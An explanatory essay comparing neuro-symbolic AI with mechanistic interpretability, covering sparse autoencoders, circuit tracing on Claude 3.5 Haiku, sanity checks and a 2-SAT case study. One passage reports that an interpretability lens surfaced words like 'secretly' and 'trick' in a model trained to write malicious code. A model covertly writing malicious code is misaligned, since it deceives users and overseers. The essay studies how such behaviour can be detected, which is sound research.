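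In an encouraging case from the MultiplexNet paper, a network learned to read handwritten digits with 97.5% accuracy from sums of images, without any labels. However, the rule of addition would also have allowed it to call every digit 0. The results depended on the network's random starting point, and the paper gives the accuracy of only the five best runs, which the team chose without using labels. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that networks may learn properties other than the intended ones. They call this a concern today and hope that future systems will handle it.

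### How often neuro-symbolic systems are interpretable

Michel--Delétie and Sarker, in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, searched more than 10,000 conference papers from 2021 and 2022 and found 54 that used neuro-symbolic methods mainly to make AI more trustworthy. Sixteen of the 54 used methods that learn rules, which the review treats as interpretable by nature. Of another 34 it classified, 24 were interpretable by design, eight offered post hoc explanations and two were unclear.

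These figures support Belle's case, but they are not a success rate for the field, because the review left out papers without trustworthiness as a central aim. It also cautions that neuro-symbolic systems "are not always interpretable". Researchers tend to judge the interpretability of their own systems. Few of the papers tested explanations on users, and many did not check whether the explanations matched the actual decisions.

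*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) covers 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. About 29% extract symbols from a network after training, 26% inject them during training, and 45% combine symbolic and neural systems more closely. The first group often produces surrogate models, so Belle's worry about faithfulness applies to symbolic explanations too. The second group most often aims to make networks robust and able to satisfy constraints, but a network can be both and remain a black box. There is good evidence that researchers can build systems with readable parts, but studies with human subjects are scarce here as well, so there is much less evidence that the people who need explanations can use them.

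### Scaling and the mathematics of 2026

Belle and Marcus also reject the view that larger networks and more data will overcome the weaknesses of neural models ("scaling is all you need"). They cite 2025 studies by Apple and Salesforce in which language models struggled to carry out procedures exactly, and infer that a solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable". Belle made a similar case in August 2026, according to Cambridge Spark's summary of a podcast interview, *Why Scaling Won't Fix What's Actually Wrong With AI* (2026). However, Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026) note in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* that the success of neural systems since 2017 has led people to question whether neuro-symbolic methods can compete.

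In November 2025, Belle made a stronger claim about deep learning, telling Future Medicine that "all it's really doing is putting together pieces that it has seen" and that it could not come up with things "no one has ever thought of". Belle was mainly discussing drug discovery but worded the claim generally.

Six months later, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports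 that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.

Both results count against Belle's claim about novelty. The Erdős result is the clearer evidence, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the models only recombined known ideas, that would not be much of a limit, because most human proofs do the same and recombination would have settled a question that had been open for 80 years.

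The case for symbolic verification is stronger. A computer checked the Navier–Stokes proof, so nobody has to trust the agents' claim that it is correct. In an undated essay, *Beyond Large Language Models*, Belle argues for this division of labour, in which a neural network proposes solutions and a symbolic system verifies them. The essay's example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in a formal language. Belle also notes that competition mathematics has clear rules and verifiable solutions, and that less formal problems are harder.

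It is less clear that the results vindicate neuro-symbolic AI as a whole. Belle counts a language model that writes and runs a script as neuro-symbolic, a standard that most coding assistants also meet. Almost any success could count as neuro-symbolic under so broad a definition, which makes the claim that the approach is "likely necessary" hard to test. The Erdős proof also didn't need a symbolic checker to be accepted, since mathematicians read it.

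Neither result settles whether people can inspect a model's reasoning. Readers can check every line of a proof the model outputs without learning why it tried that construction or what it would do with the next problem. This hardly matters in mathematics, because a valid proof establishes the theorem however someone found it. But no such proof can show that refusing a loan was right, so it still matters how the model reached that decision.

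## How the position compares with mechanistic interpretability

Belle's argument starts from the fact that people cannot follow a neural network's decision logic. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to change this by reverse-engineering the computation inside trained networks. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is still unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that matter most for safety.

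Belle's main texts contain no position on mechanistic interpretability. The following comparison applies Belle's published criteria but is not Belle's own verdict.

### From activations to features

When a network processes a text, each of its units produces a number called an activation. Researchers can record all these numbers, but a single unit rarely represents a single concept. One suspected reason is that networks represent more concepts than they have units.

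Suppose a network stores three concepts in two numbers, with each concept as a direction:

```
A = (1, 0)     B = (−0.5, 0.87)     C = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

If only B is present, at strength 2, the activations are (−1, 1.74). The first number alone isn't enough to tell B from C, because both lower it by the same amount. Someone who knows the three directions can tell from both numbers that B is present.

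A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions from recorded activations. In its simplest form it computes

```
f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ
```

Here x is the list of recorded activations, and f gives the strength of each learned direction, or feature. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from the features. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises heavy use of features.

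The example shows why the penalty is needed. B at strength 2 rebuilds the activations exactly, but so does a mixture of A at 1, B at 3 and C at 1, because equal amounts of A, B and C cancel out. The penalty is 2λ for B alone and 5λ for the mixture, so training favours B alone. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and name it.

### Texas, California and a sum

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces how features affect one another using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. The transcoder learns to predict the outputs of the MLP layers so that its features can replace those layers. Like the autoencoder, it is penalized for using many features.

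This gives a replacement model. For a given prompt, the researchers copy the original model's attention patterns and add error terms for whatever the transcoder missed. The direct effect of feature s on feature t is then a simple product:

```
effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)
```

The researchers draw the features as a graph with these effects as arrows, and remove the parts that matter least.

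Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more likely. The graph also has a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

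Since the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the team changed features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. The team then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, noted which features represented California, and substituted them for the Texas features when running the Dallas prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento".

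This result meets two of Belle's criteria. It is contrastive, because the Texas features explain why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". It also answers a counterfactual question about the model's own computation, which Belle says requires knowledge of the mechanism.

The team also asked the model for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. When the team asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Belle warned in 2019 that a rationalisation of a black box need not be faithful. In this case the model itself produced the rationalisation, and researchers could check it against the graph.

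A medical example is closer to the decisions that concern Belle. Lindsey and colleagues described to the model a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked for one more symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the researchers had not mentioned it. After they suppressed these features, the model's top suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis that was also in the graph. They caution that this does not justify trusting such models without medical experts.

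These examples are cases where the method worked. It gave the team satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. If the same rate held for loan decisions, a bank would lack a satisfying explanation for about three in four applicants.

### Why an intervention is better evidence than a good fit

A replacement model is a surrogate, so Belle's doubts about approximations seem to apply to it too, but it is tested differently. Users of LIME judge a surrogate by how closely its outputs match the black box's, and two models can give the same outputs for different reasons, as ProPublica's model and COMPAS may have done. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises this problem for transcoders, but points out that the Texas test is partly independent of the surrogate because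 researchers observe the result in the original model. If the original had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have produced "Sacramento".

Interventions don't remove the problem of locality. In the earlier example, the black box multiplies income by job security, so changing the income of an applicant without job security doesn't affect the output. An intervention would therefore confirm LIME's misleading finding that income doesn't matter. The team's diagrams, called attribution graphs, also cover one prompt at a time. To find interactions like the one between income and job security, researchers have to change several features together and repeat the test on many prompts.

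### Missing parts and doubtful names

The graphs leave out some of the computation. The method copies the attention patterns, so it can't explain them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer back to option B but did not show how the model had picked out 1945 as the right year.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the replacement model reproduces the original exactly on a given prompt because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture, so exact agreement is no evidence that the features are right. Without the error terms, the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model matched that model's most likely next word 50% of the time, in a test that excluded easy predictions.

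Newer designs are only slightly better. On 100 prompts, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 for its new design and 0.577 for a standard one with the same number of active features. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features alone, so more than a third of the influence in the new design still came from error terms.

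The interventions are also coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and chose the layer where the change had the greatest effect. The same change had reasonably similar effects in the replacement model and the original one layer later, but the effects diverged considerably over further layers.

A feature's name can also be broader than what the feature represents. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", but no single feature was active for all twelve. A feature that appears to be for saying "during" may cover only some of the contexts in which the model says it.

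Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raise a more basic doubt. They built artificial data with known features, and three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of them, despite accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. On real networks, they compared trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random:

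| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the output by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most here because it means some intervention tests are too easy to pass. The Texas test used a transcoder and required one particular city as the output, so it seems harder to pass by luck. Still, a successful intervention is stronger evidence when researchers show that a random alternative would have failed.

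The Jacobian lens, a method Anthropic published in July 2026, labels a model's activations with words from the model's own vocabulary. For each layer, it calculates how a small change in the activations would affect the words the model might output later, averaged across a thousand prompts. Researchers can then list the words that any given activation makes more likely. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, these lists included "secretly" and "trick" for a model with a trained tendency to write malicious code. When the researchers suppressed the representations the lens finds, models still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. The paper calls the lens approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that the model can express as a single token (a word or part of one).

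### Four questions

The two approaches give different answers to four questions that follow from Belle's criteria.

| Question | Symbolic rules | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| What do people inspect? | The rules, but not a network that supplies their symbols | Features and connections inside a trained network |
| Whose vocabulary do they use? | Usually the designer's, chosen before training | Usually the researchers', chosen after training |
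| How do they test faithfulness? | The rules are the computation; labelled examples can test the symbols | They change features and see whether the output changes as predicted |
| What is guaranteed? | Any constraint built into the output layer holds for every input | Nothing beyond the cases tested |

In the MultiplexNet example, a constraint guarantees that a radio transmitter will never use a forbidden frequency. No number of attribution graphs could establish that, though only examining the network could explain why the transmitter chose one permitted frequency over another. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

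Both vocabularies can mislead, as the designer's did in the driving example. A researcher examining that network might notice that its "red light" feature was active for pedestrians. Mechanistic methods could therefore help detect reasoning shortcuts in the systems Belle favours.

By Belle and Papantonis's standards, tracing makes a network partly decomposable but not simulatable. Even after the team removes the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Experts have to group and simplify these before anyone else can use them, and Lindsey and colleagues admit that their simplifications are subjective. A refused applicant would then need the result explained in everyday terms. Belle and Marcus's description of neural networks as black boxes is slightly too sweeping for 2026, since researchers can follow parts of some computations, but it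 still fits most of what these networks do.

### Build from known parts or take the network apart

The AI researcher David Krueger argues that it may be easier to build a system from parts people understand than to reverse-engineer one they don't. If reverse-engineering succeeded completely, it would yield a description of the system in understandable parts, and engineers might reach that description sooner by starting with such parts. Belle similarly prefers writing or learning an interpretable model.

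Addition is a good example for Krueger's argument. A programmer can write the school method in a few lines that work for numbers of any length, whereas researchers needed a transcoder with millions of features to find out how Claude adds two-digit numbers, and their explanation was incomplete.

But the model also uses addition in cases for which few people would think to write a rule. Lindsey and colleagues found that one of its addition features was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model was predicting the year of publication, 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. A language model handles a vast number of such cases, and nobody has yet built a system with comparable abilities entirely from parts that people understand.

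Another reply is that symbolic systems don't remove the need for reverse-engineering. When a neural network supplies the symbols, clear rules don't explain their grounding, meaning how the network connects them to pixels. Krueger's argument is therefore most convincing for data that already come as meaningful entries, such as loan applications and medical records, and least convincing for images and text.

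Barez and colleagues also cover options in between, such as training networks with sparser features, weights or attention so that they are easier to reverse-engineer later. For a network already in use, the choice is between reverse-engineering it and replacing it.

### Logic as a tool for reverse-engineering

In February 2025, Belle and three colleagues organised a seminar on logic and neural networks at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Their report, *Logic and Neural Networks* (Belle, Benedikt and colleagues, 2025), credits the discussions to all 38 participants. One group considered recent work that uses logical constraints to explain how a network works internally, for instance by analysing how its neurons correlate when it processes particular images. The group listed as an open problem how to isolate the parts of a network that correspond to a particular constraint.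 In an ordinary network that had learned to keep off the emergency band, this would mean finding the units responsible for that behaviour.

The report acknowledges theoretical results showing that logical formulas can be hard to use for direct explanation. It also acknowledges that methods for proving logical properties of networks do not yet scale to very deep ones.

*Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches on a small scale. Solving a 2-SAT problem means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has two parts, such as "x₁ or not x₂". The researchers trained a two-layer network on problems with ten conditions and up to five variables, and it answered 99.76% of test problems correctly. They found that the first layer parses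 the conditions and the second checks them against different assignments.

To judge such a finding, the team requires a readable program with one step for each part of the network, and a way to translate between activations and symbols. The program must then satisfy four axioms, each with probability at least 1 − ε on random problems:

- Each step, given the translated input of the matching part, produces the same symbols as that part.
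- The program's steps up to any point produce the same symbols as the network's parts up to that point.
- Replacing one part of the network with the matching step leaves the final answer unchanged.
- Replacing all the parts up to any point with the matching steps also leaves the answer unchanged.

Checking each step separately is not enough because errors can accumulate. If ten steps each fail on 1% of problems, together they could fail on as many as 10%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known earlier analysis of a network that did modular addition checked the steps only separately.

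The team used decision trees to interpret the second layer. The trees are surrogates, but the axioms test them against the network's internal steps as well as its answers. The team reports evidence that its program satisfies the axioms. Because this evidence comes from a sample of problems, it is weaker than the guarantee that a built-in constraint provides.

An engineer who knows the method can also predict how the network would cope with larger problems, which the test score does not show. Five variables allow only 32 assignments, but each extra variable doubles the number, so a network that works by trying out assignments would soon become impractical.
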